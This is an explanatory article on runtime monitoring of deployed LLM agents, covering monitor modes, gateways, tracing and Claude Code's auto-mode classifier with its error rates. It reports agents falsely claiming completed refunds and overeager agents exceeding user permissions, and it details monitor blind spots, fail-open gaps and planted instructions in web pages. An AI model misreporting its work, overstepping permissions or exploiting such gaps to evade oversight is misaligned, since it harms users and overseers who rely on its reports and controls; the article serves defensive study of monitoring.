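# Runtime monitoring of deployed LLM agents: live, sidecar, batch and simulation modes

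## What an agent does at run time, and the four ways to watch it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) run in a loop with tools, so that some of its output becomes actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or making a payment. Runtime monitoring means checking what the agent does, either while it runs or from records of its runs, and responding when its behaviour is wrong. The monitor that does the checking may be a fixed rule, a small statistical classifier or a second language model.

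Organisations already run agents in finance, technology and healthcare, mostly under close human supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed systems in 2025 and found that 68% of the systems took at most 10 steps before a human intervened. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so the figure is a rough guide. Agents have also gained more power to act. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

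### One turn of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A customer-service agent can work the same way. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken.

1. The message reaches the orchestration layer, the software that runs the loop. Many papers call it the harness.
2. The orchestration layer builds a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message.
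3. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, a command or an outside service. Here it requests the order record.
4. The orchestration layer runs the call. The model cannot run anything by itself.
5. The orchestration layer adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, perhaps with a call that fetches the refund policy and then one that issues the refund.
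6. The model stops requesting tools and writes a reply. The turn ends and the customer can answer.

A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Step 4 produces the effects on the world, but the customer sees only the text from step 6. A coding agent's main output is often the changed code rather than the closing message, and the refund agent's is the money it refunds. Someone who reads only the replies has to rely on the model's account of what it did.

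An agent's trajectory is the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run, and a trace is the stored record of it. Codex sends the full conversation history with every request to the model, so anyone who can read the requests can follow most of the run. But part of the model's reasoning is encrypted and sent with a readable summary, and when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. An operator who wants a complete trace has to store it during the run.

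### Why a run can fail when every request succeeds

Conventional software monitoring counts crashes, error codes and slow responses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes checks on infrastructure and service levels as operational monitoring and separates them from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. An agent can pass every operational check and still not work as intended.

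Sometimes the problem starts in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a catalogue service how many samples match two conditions. The documentation misnames one of the filters, so the service ignores that filter and returns a well-formed count of everything that matches the other condition, with no error anywhere.

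*SilentProbe* (Li, 2026) deliberately provoked failures of this sort by sending 219 altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When the service's specification expressed a constraint in machine-checkable form, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the constraint appeared only as prose in the documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. In full agent runs, the models detected 12% of the silent failures and repaired none, and in 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find. These rates describe what happens after a bad request, not how often agents make one.

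The agent's own reply can also be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this false success and looked for it in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and checks the final state of the database. False success occurred in about 6% of all runs. It made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Because telecom was the only such domain and had just 15 cases, Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis.

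A run can end with the right database entry and still be wrong because the agent skipped a check that the policy requires. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a related benchmark had counted as successes.

There is less evidence from real operation. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. In each incident, the system was failing for a period while every automated indicator stayed green. In one, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news items. The model turned the error text into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The study included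 only incidents with a silent period, so it cannot show how common silent failures are relative to ordinary crashes, and the system's own operators classified the incidents.

Srikumar and Nguyen accept the value of restricting agents with isolated environments and limits on their actions. They object to arguments for doing this instead of watching agents, because such limits only cover failures somebody predicted. For example, a cap on refund amounts stops a very large mistaken refund but not a small one paid to the wrong customer.

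### The parts of a monitor

Any monitor has an input, a method of scoring, a moment of decision and a set of possible responses.

A monitor's input limits how well it can work. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tested this with a scripted workflow in which the agent may send an incident report only after approval for that same incident. The script contained eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. With complete event data, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the two legitimate reports. Ferrando then removed the label that tied each event to its incident. One unsafe report got out, because approval for incident A now looked like approval for incident B. In a third test, the approval monitor received the outgoing tool traffic but not the approval step, and it blocked both legitimate reports. Eight hand-written requests can't show how often this happens, but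 other monitors can fail for the same reason. For example, a monitor that receives the refund call without the order record cannot tell whether the amount is right. What a monitor receives depends on where it is placed, for instance at a gateway, a service through which the agent's traffic must pass.

Scoring turns the input into a verdict. A rule might require a manager's approval for any refund above a set amount. At each step, *SafetyDrift* (2026) works out how the proposed action would change the safety state of the run, using fixed rules for 85% of steps and a language model for the rest. It then looks up the probability that a run in that state will reach a violation within a set number of further steps, and intervenes if the probability exceeds a threshold. Other monitors score drift, which is how far behaviour departs from a stated reference.

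Ferrando distinguishes a held decision, where the software keeps an operation waiting until the monitor's verdict arrives, from passive observation, where the monitor only receives a report of the operation. A monitor may be notified before a tool runs and still be unable to stop the call, because the software isn't waiting for a verdict. A verdict that arrives after dispatch can support a later response, but it cannot prevent that operation.

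The mildest response is to log the event. A monitor can also warn the agent or a person, pause the run until someone approves, block the action or replace it with a safer one. Undoing a completed action means, in most cases, taking a second action to compensate for the first, and this is often impossible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages among the irreversible actions. A shop that refunds the wrong customer can ask for the money back but may not get it.

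Warning an agent about a suspect result often doesn't stop the agent from reporting it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that agents warned about a suspect count still reported it in 64.4% of runs, and in 77.4% of runs where a language model acting as judge had flagged the count. When the harness decided what to do with the failed result, for instance by withholding it, the outcome depended far less on the model.

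### The four modes

The moment of decision and the available responses are enough to sort monitors into four modes.

In live mode, the monitor judges every message or action before it takes effect. The orchestration layer holds the refund call until the monitor has judged it, so the monitor can still block the refund, change it or refer it to a person. The agent has to wait, but many deployments can tolerate some delay. Of the practitioners who answered Pan and colleagues' question about response times, 66% allowed their agents to take minutes or longer.

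In sidecar mode, the monitor runs in parallel with the agent and intervenes only when it detects drift. It can pause the session, correct the agent or call a person. The action that triggered the alarm, such as a refund, may already have gone through, but the monitor can still stop later ones.

In batch mode, the monitor reviews recorded runs after they finish, either soon afterward or at set intervals, so it is too late to change them. The operator can still try to recover the money, write to the customer, and correct the instructions or tools for future runs.

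Operators use simulation mode before real users interact with the agent. The agent handles replayed or synthetic requests with stand-in tools, so nothing it does moves real money. At this stage, the operator can still change the agent and decide whether to release it.

A monitor can also run in shadow operation, where it sits in the path of live traffic and scores everything but blocks nothing. A bad refund would still go through. Operators use shadow operation to learn how a monitor behaves before they let it block actions.

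These names are not an industry standard. Rao and colleagues describe the field's common terminology as "nascent", and their definition of monitoring covers only the period after deployment, which would exclude simulation. Partnership on AI uses "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that track an agent as it works and either halt it or escalate to a human, which fits both live and sidecar mode. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) uses "runtime monitoring" to mean that the agent reviews its own recent trace at checkpoints during the run, using a list of known failure types. It is safer to classify a system by when it delivers its verdict and what that verdict can still change.

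Some systems fall under more than one mode. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor with two checkpoints. The first comes after a tool runs and before the agent receives the result. That is too late to stop a refund but early enough to correct the agent's next step. The second comes after the agent writes a reply and before the harness accepts it, so the reply can still change. Operators also combine monitors deliberately. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, since no single control catches every failure. Combining monitors can also reduce computation. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen its models' outputs for policy violations. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged.

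### False alarms, misses and delay

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that a monitor flags. If it flags 3 of every 100 proper refunds, the rate is 3%. The false negative rate is the share of unacceptable behaviour that it fails to flag. Both rates depend on whether they are counted per action or per session, since a monitor that checks every tool call has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session.

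People who read the alerts tend to notice how many of them are wrong. When bad behaviour is rare, even a modest false positive rate can make half of the alerts false alarms. Advani trained a small text classifier to distinguish false successes from runs in which the agent had really succeeded. False successes made up about 7% of the runs. Set to flag 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, a false negative rate of 28%. Half of its flags were false alarms, although its false positive rate, calculated from Advani's figures, was only a little over 5%.

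A stricter threshold makes the monitor catch more unacceptable behavior but also disrupt more acceptable work. *SafetyDrift* treats the threshold as a policy setting that the operator chooses. *Learn then Bet* (2026) instead trains the monitor with an error budget, so the limit on false interventions affects what the monitor learns.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of a fault and the alarm. A live monitor that catches a bad action at once has almost no delay. In Wu's assistant system, the silent phase lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. The harm depends on what the agent does during the delay, so the number of actions is sometimes a better measure than time.

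### The refund agent in numbers

The worked example from here on is the shop's refund agent. It handles 10,000 sessions a day and makes 12 tool calls in each, or 120,000 actions a day. Refunds make up 5% of these actions. Twelve actions a day are harmful, each in a different session.

All of these numbers are assumptions rather than figures from a real shop. The volume is at least plausible, since 26% of the deployed systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day, and 43% served hundreds.

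## Where the monitor sits: gateways, proxies and hooks

A monitor can check only the data that reaches it. The shop can attach one to its refund agent in four places: between the customer and the orchestration layer, between the orchestration layer and the model, between the orchestration layer and the tools, or inside the orchestration layer. A monitor in any of the first three places usually runs in a gateway. One inside the orchestration layer runs at a hook, which is a point where the software calls extra code before or after a step.

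### Four places to attach a monitor

A customer-facing gateway receives customers' messages and the agent's replies. It can block an abusive message before it reaches the agent, or hold back a reply that reveals another customer's address. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical request into eight stages. Only the first and last, the user's prompt and the final response, pass through the gateway. The tool calls happen in between. When the agent writes that it has refunded $40, the gateway has no record of whether any money moved, so it would miss the false successes that Advani found.

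A gateway in front of the model receives much more, because each request repeats the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. The model's response contains the next tool call, so the gateway can prevent the call by holding the response. It cannot observe the call itself. The orchestration layer might retry a refund or change its amount, and the gateway gets the result only in the next request to the model, which is never sent if the run crashes straight after the refund. The gateway may also miss steps that the software takes without calling the model, such as asking a manager for approval on a separate screen.

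Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP gateway lets the agent reach several servers' tools through one address. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven of these products and distinguishes gateways that show the agent every tool from those that give it functions to search for tools. A gateway can therefore limit which tools the agent sees as well as which it can use. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) leaves forbidden tools off the list shown to the agent and checks permission again at each call, in case the model invents a tool name or picks one up from an attacker's text.

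A monitor at the tool boundary receives the exact refund call and the payment service's raw response, but not the conversation. A $40 refund therefore looks the same whether the customer reported a broken kettle or only asked about delivery times.

A hook in the orchestration layer can receive the conversation, the proposed call, the result and any approval together. It also covers tools that run inside the orchestration layer's own process, whose calls never cross a network. But the check depends on the software around it. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that MCP does not require the orchestration layer to run a safety check before a tool call, and that an agent that controls that process could skip the check. The organisation also has to add the hook to every orchestration layer it uses, while a single gateway can serve them all.

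### One request through a gateway

PayPal's *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a gateway that the company built in front of models using Envoy, an open-source proxy. In September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled millions of requests a day for over 100 models.

1. The caller presents an internal credential, which the gateway links to a person or a registered application.
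2. The gateway holds the request until it has read which model the caller wants. If the caller is a person, it gathers facts such as their place in the organisation and their spending so far, and passes them to a rule engine called Open Policy Agent, which returns a decision. For some uses the gateway also searches the prompt for personal and payment data, and then blocks the request or replaces the data.
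3. The gateway adds the vendor's credential, translates the request into the vendor's format and forwards it.
4. A small program inside the proxy translates each piece of the response as it arrives and counts the tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge.
5. The gateway calculates the cost and writes a record of the request.

In a benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a request, and 11 milliseconds or less to 99% of requests. The refund agent calls its model about 13 times in a session, once for each tool call and once for the closing reply, so a gateway this fast would add roughly 50 milliseconds per session. The real figure could be higher because the benchmark used a stand-in for the model, left out all processing of the response, and had every simulated user share one credential, which let the gateway look up the caller in its own memory.

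PayPal's gateway mainly controls who may use which model, how much they spend and what data leaves the company. It does not check whether an agent's actions are sensible. A separate service governs access to tools, and PayPal lists policy checks on agents' actions as work in progress. The paper is therefore useful on how to run a monitor in the path of traffic, but it contains no results on how well such a monitor detects bad behaviour. All of its operating figures come from PayPal itself.

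### Changing the rules while traffic flows

PayPal's administrators save their rules in a central database. A separate program packs the rules, the list of models and a copy of the organisation chart into a versioned bundle. Each copy of the gateway regularly checks for a new bundle and loads it without restarting. If a reload fails, the gateway keeps the last version that worked. If the first bundle is faulty, the rule engine does not serve any requests.

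Keeping the old rules avoids an outage, but a newly saved rule meant to stop a harmful practice may not be in force. The management interface therefore shows the saved and enforced versions separately.

New rules start in shadow mode, and the gateway doesn't use them to block anyone until administrators have seen the results and understand the effect. Sasidharan and colleagues want to prevent a faulty rule from taking AI tools offline for the whole company. A new spending limit at PayPal can also block people the moment it takes effect, because it counts money already spent in the current day, week or month.

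In observability mode, the Envoy proxy sends traffic to an outside service and ignores any response, according to Envoy's *External processing service (proto)*. A slow or broken monitor then doesn't delay the traffic, so this mode is a cautious way to try out a monitor whose speed is still unknown.

Suppose the shop is considering a rule that sends a refund to a manager when the order is more than 60 days old. A week of shadow operation would show what share of the 6,000 daily refunds the rule would hold. If it would hold 5%, managers would have 300 refunds a day to review, and the shop might decide to narrow the rule before enforcing it.

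Shadow operation cannot show how the agent reacts to a refusal, since nothing refuses it. When refused, the agent might try another tool or tell the customer that the refund went through. A count of flagged refunds also excludes bad refunds that the rule missed, so somebody has to look for those among the sessions the rule passed.

Updates to the gateway's own software can interrupt sessions too. PayPal's voice calls last up to 30 minutes, so during an update the old copy of the gateway stops accepting new connections and waits up to an hour for existing ones to end. The company reports making more than ten updates during live calls without dropping a call.

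### When the monitor is down

The operator has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when the monitor does not respond. A gateway that refuses the traffic fails closed, and one that lets it pass fails open. PayPal's gateway does both, depending on which part has failed. It rejects requests when the service that checks identity and policy is unavailable or a data-protection check cannot finish, but lets traffic continue when the service that collects metrics goes down. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that an access rule is worthless if it silently lapses during an outage, while a gap in the metrics is no reason to stop people working.

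If the refund agent's monitor went down for ten minutes, with traffic spread evenly over the day, failing closed would stop about 830 actions in some 70 sessions. Failing open would let through an average of one harmful action in every twelve such outages. On these figures, failing open is better unless a harmful action is very expensive. This assumes that the outage is an accident. An attacker who can crash the monitor will act while it is down, so the average no longer applies.

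The shop could treat tools differently while the monitor is down, for example by refusing refunds but still letting the agent look up orders. About 42 refunds would then have to wait, and most customers would notice nothing. Other harmful actions, such as sending a message that contains someone else's address, would still get through.

A gateway can fail open only if it is still running when a service behind it fails. If the gateway itself crashes, the agent cannot reach its model or tools unless the operator has left another route open, and traffic could also use that route to bypass the monitor when the gateway is working.

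Getting a person's approval can take much longer than restarting a failed service. *Mandato* (2026), a tool-call proxy that fails closed, sets aside calls that need approval so the connection doesn't stay open while the person decides.

### Inspecting streamed text

Models produce text a piece at a time, and chat interfaces often display each piece as it arrives. A gateway that inspects replies can wait for the whole reply, but the customer may then see a blank screen for several seconds. If it forwards each piece as it arrives, part of a bad reply reaches the customer before the monitor has enough text to judge. A single piece may also be meaningless on its own, as when a card number is split across several pieces.

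PayPal chose speed, so by default the program inside the proxy passes on each piece of the reply as soon as it is complete. The metrics service gets a copy but can't block the reply. The gateway's data protection therefore works mostly on the prompt. However, if the gateway has replaced personal data in the prompt with realistic substitutes, it must also process the reply to restore the original values.

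One compromise is to hold back a short stretch of text. This would catch a card number but not a misleading explanation that runs over several sentences.

Tool calls are easier to handle because the orchestration layer cannot run a call until all of its arguments have arrived. A gateway in front of the model can therefore pass text to the customer without interruption and hold only the call, such as a refund, until the monitor returns a verdict.

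### Traffic that never reaches the gateway

An agent's actions can take different routes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an action can take effect, and which of them a control would check in each of eight set-ups. The table gives five of the set-ups. The last places the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs open files and network connections.

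| Position of the control | Routes it always checks, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Full content of the tool call |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | Full content of the tool call |
| Permission checks in the orchestration layer | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
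| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Kernel monitors cover the most activity but provide the least context for it. A kernel monitor can record that a program opened a connection to the payment service, but the record does not show which customer's session caused this or which tool the agent was using. It also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent. Adding a gateway to the orchestration layer's own checks provides more detail about the routes those checks already cover, but does not cover any new routes.

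Toyoda and colleagues then tested the set-ups by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. With permission checks and a gateway together, the controls evaluated all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed credentials. The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, checked only seven actions, well short of what its position allows. It missed the other eight, including every tool call, because it had no hook for them.

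The test covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table rests on analysis. The study also did not examine whether the monitor judged the checked actions correctly.

How much this matters depends on the agent. A coding agent that can run any command can use most of these routes. The refund agent has a handful of fixed tools, and if none can run code or open arbitrary connections, most of the routes are unavailable to it.

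Operators can also make other routes unusable. PayPal's applications never hold a vendor's key, so they cannot use one to call the vendor directly. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. The shop could do the same with its payment service, so that a program could not pay a refund by another route.

A gateway logs only the traffic it handles, so the shop needs a second source to find requests that bypass it. Each night, the shop can compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the gateway's log. Any refund that appears only in the provider's list bypassed the gateway.

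### Two meanings of "sidecar"

In infrastructure engineering, a sidecar is a helper process that runs beside an application, often a proxy that carries the application's network traffic. Alibaba Cloud's *Customize request and response handling with the Envoy ext_proc filter* describes a set-up in which a filter intercepts traffic at the sidecar and forwards it to an outside service, which can change the traffic or check the caller's authorisation.

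A process in a sidecar container can hold a request until a verdict arrives. A monitor that uses it this way works in live mode, despite the container's name. "Sidecar mode" refers only to timing, so a monitor in that mode may run on a distant server and read a stream of traces.

### What to record

PayPal's record of each request contains the caller, the model, the token counts, the cost and the outcome. The published list of fields includes no text from prompts or replies. These fields are enough for billing and for tracing a rejected request. A similar record for the refund agent would show 13 calls to the model, but not that the money went to the wrong customer.

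PayPal's first logging system sent records through an in-memory queue and silently lost them when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a caller disconnected early. The engineers moved logging to the proxy's access log, which records a request even when the gateway rejects it or the connection breaks. This matters for monitoring because reviewers often most need the records of broken and rejected runs. With the new design, a crash can lose a few seconds of entries.

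To follow an agent's behaviour, a reviewer needs a trace of its individual steps. Traces are usually made up of spans, and *A²E* (2026) describes a span as a record of one step with its start, end and status. Each span also identifies the step that led to it, so the reviewer can find, for example, the model call that led to a refund.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for operational records, including those of agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for each agent invocation, with fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model and the tokens used. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual model calls and tool calls. A refund session would produce one agent span, 13 model spans and 12 tool spans, which comes to 260,000 spans a day across all sessions.

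By default, these spans leave out the instructions, messages, tool call arguments and tool results. A default trace would show that the agent called the refund tool at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not the amount or the recipient. To review behaviour as well as speed and cost, an operator has to turn on content recording.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists their status as "Development" and notes that they now extend to workflows and MCP operations. Greptime (2026) describes an earlier change, which separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents in the same process. OpenTelemetry tells existing libraries to keep using the old version of the conventions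 unless someone switches them to the new one. Two parts of one system may therefore use different field names for the same step, and a monitor that reads the traces has to handle both.

Requests are also harder to follow when several agents work on them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which each of five agents writes its own log, so following a request between agents requires joining the logs. If the agents passed a shared trace identifier with each request, the logs could be joined directly.

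Traces can easily leave out useful items. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) argues that a trace for diagnosis must include the identity of each agent and the decisions of any safety checks, as well as the model and tool calls. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records safety checks by default, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026). Zhang and colleagues also propose logging the source of every document the agent retrieves, with a digital fingerprint of the text. If a web page's owner removed hidden instructions after the agent had read them, the fingerprint would show that the page had changed. Theirs is a position paper and does not test how many attacks this logging would catch.

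### Storage, retention and privacy

Full traces take up more storage than the conversations themselves, because each request to the model repeats the history. Suppose the refund agent's first request contains 8 kilobytes of text, and each tool call and its result add 2 kilobytes. The 13 requests in a session then grow from 8 to 32 kilobytes and total 260 kilobytes, of which only 32 are distinct text. At 10,000 sessions a day, full traces take up 2.6 gigabytes a day, compared with 0.32 gigabytes for the distinct text alone.

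Either is manageable for the shop, but the gap widens quickly as the number of calls grows. Under the same assumptions, a coding agent that made 200 tool calls would send about 42 megabytes to convey 0.4 megabytes of distinct text. Storing each message once, with spans that refer to it, avoids the repetition. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately, partly because the operator can then restrict who reads the content without restricting who reads the timings.

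Operators often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample can measure average speed, but it is likely to miss rare faults. If the shop kept a random 1% of sessions, it would keep a harmful one about every eight days. It would do better to keep every session that contains a refund, or every session that a lightweight check flags.

The traces contain names, addresses, order histories and anything else customers type, including details about other people. OpenTelemetry warns that message content is likely to include personal data. Removing this data before storage protects customers but can also remove the evidence. If a masking tool blanks out the names on an order and a refund, a reviewer cannot tell whether they match. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve the comparison, but anyone with the key could recover the names. Automatic detection of personal data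 is also imperfect: Sasidharan and colleagues report that the accuracy of PayPal's detector varies with the type of data, and they claim only that it reduces exposure.

Monitoring an agent also records how staff use it. PayPal links usage to individual developers and can send senior managers a digest when someone's spending passes a threshold. It keeps per-request detail in a store with restricted access and mostly out of the general metrics.

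Deleting traces early reduces the harm from a leak but limits how far back an investigation can go. One failure in Wu's assistant system went undetected for 60 days, and an operator who deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the record of how it began. The shop could delete message content after a few weeks, keep tool names, timings and outcomes for longer, and keep the full trace of a flagged session until the investigation ends.

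## Live mode: judging every action before it takes effect

A live monitor holds each action until it reaches a verdict. Fixed rules can return a verdict in milliseconds, as they do in PayPal's gateway, but they cover only the cases someone wrote down. A language model can also judge cases nobody foresaw, such as a refund agent cancelling the wrong one of a customer's two open orders. Anthropic has published error rates for one such monitor, the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code, and outside researchers have tested it too.

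By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. Some turned the requests off. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides in the user's place whether to allow an action. In August 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends this change with new test results.

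Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user allowed. In one case from the company's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's.

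### The path of one action

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, sets out the order of the checks.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a shell command, and Claude Code holds it.
2. Claude Code compares the call with fixed rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and an "allow" rule lets it run.
3. If no rule matches, Claude Code lets through actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
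4. Everything else goes to the classifier, together with the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls.
5. If the classifier allows the call, it runs. If not, the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result.

Steps 2 and 3 keep routine work fast, but the classifier doesn't check anything they let through. Auto mode therefore suspends very broad "allow" rules. A rule that permits any Python command permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules roughly this broad. Narrow rules stay in force, although according to Anthropic's configuration guide they can let a destructive argument through. Users who worry about this can send every shell command to the classifier, but they will wait longer.

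If the classifier's reply is unreadable or never arrives, Claude Code denies the action, so auto mode fails closed. Claude Code can also deny a call that another program changed after the classifier reviewed it. Without this check, the classifier might approve a $40 refund and the software might then pay $400.

The classifier's instructions are written in ordinary prose, and organisations can add their own. "Hard" rules block an action whatever the user says, and by default they cover sending data outside the organisation. "Soft" rules do not apply when the action falls under a listed exception or the user explicitly asks for that exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite a shared branch's history if the user asks it to do so on a named branch, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". The permission covers only that one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

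The shop could write similar rules. A hard rule might forbid refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase. A soft rule might block refunds above $200 unless a manager has named the order and the amount.

### What the classifier does not receive

Before the classifier gets the transcript, Claude Code removes all tool results and everything the agent wrote except its tool calls.

The agent's own text could mislead the classifier. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it, and the classifier might accept this claim. Tool results are also dangerous because they can contain text from strangers. A web page might include hidden instructions that could mislead both the agent and a classifier that read the page.

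Anthropic chose to give the classifier user messages and tool calls after testing other combinations. When the classifier also received the agent's text and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more weight. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

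This protection also leaves the classifier without facts that appear only in tool results. If the agent deletes job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. This often matters little in coding, because a command that sends passwords to an unknown address is suspicious wherever the idea came from. It would matter a lot for the refund agent, because the correct amount is in the order record, which is a tool result.

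Claude Code now gives the classifier some facts more safely. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes, the software itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Operators can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The shop could similarly fetch the order total and the original payment card from its database and pass them to the monitor, in text that neither the customer nor the agent wrote.

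A separate check scans tool results before the agent receives them. If a result seems to contain planted instructions, the check adds a warning but still passes the result on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* justifies the resulting delay on the grounds that a later review may find nothing. Once an agent has followed planted instructions to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

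### After a refusal

A run normally continues after a refusal in auto mode. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, which matters in a run with hundreds of tool calls.

The agent might keep trying blocked actions, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If false alarms were random and occurred at the rate Anthropic measured, 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million attempts. A run of three therefore has a common cause. Either the agent is repeatedly trying something dangerous, or the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems and keeps making the same mistake. According to the documentation, the second is the usual cause.

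In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, and in March Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from ending a long overnight job, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts.

The approach suits coding, where there are often several ways to reach a result. But a refund has no harmless substitute, since the customer either gets the money or doesn't. So the shop would have to pass blocked refunds to staff, and the agent would need to tell the customer that the refund is waiting for approval.

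### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single word and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the transcript and reasons in writing before it decides.

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. The second was 52 overeager actions, also from real sessions, that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

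| Set of actions | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the fast filter has stopped, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch anything the filter let through. In these tests, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the overeager ones. That is a good tradeoff if false alarms are the main nuisance, but it raised the share of overeager actions that got through to about two and a half times its previous level.

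In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

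The 17% miss rate is the least certain of these figures. It comes from a sample of only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. In May 2026 the company still reported catching roughly 83% of overeager actions.

### The classifier against human reviewers

Anthropic's August study compared the classifier with people, which helps show whether 83% is good. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

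The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had blocked. Adding a human reviewer like these testers after the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

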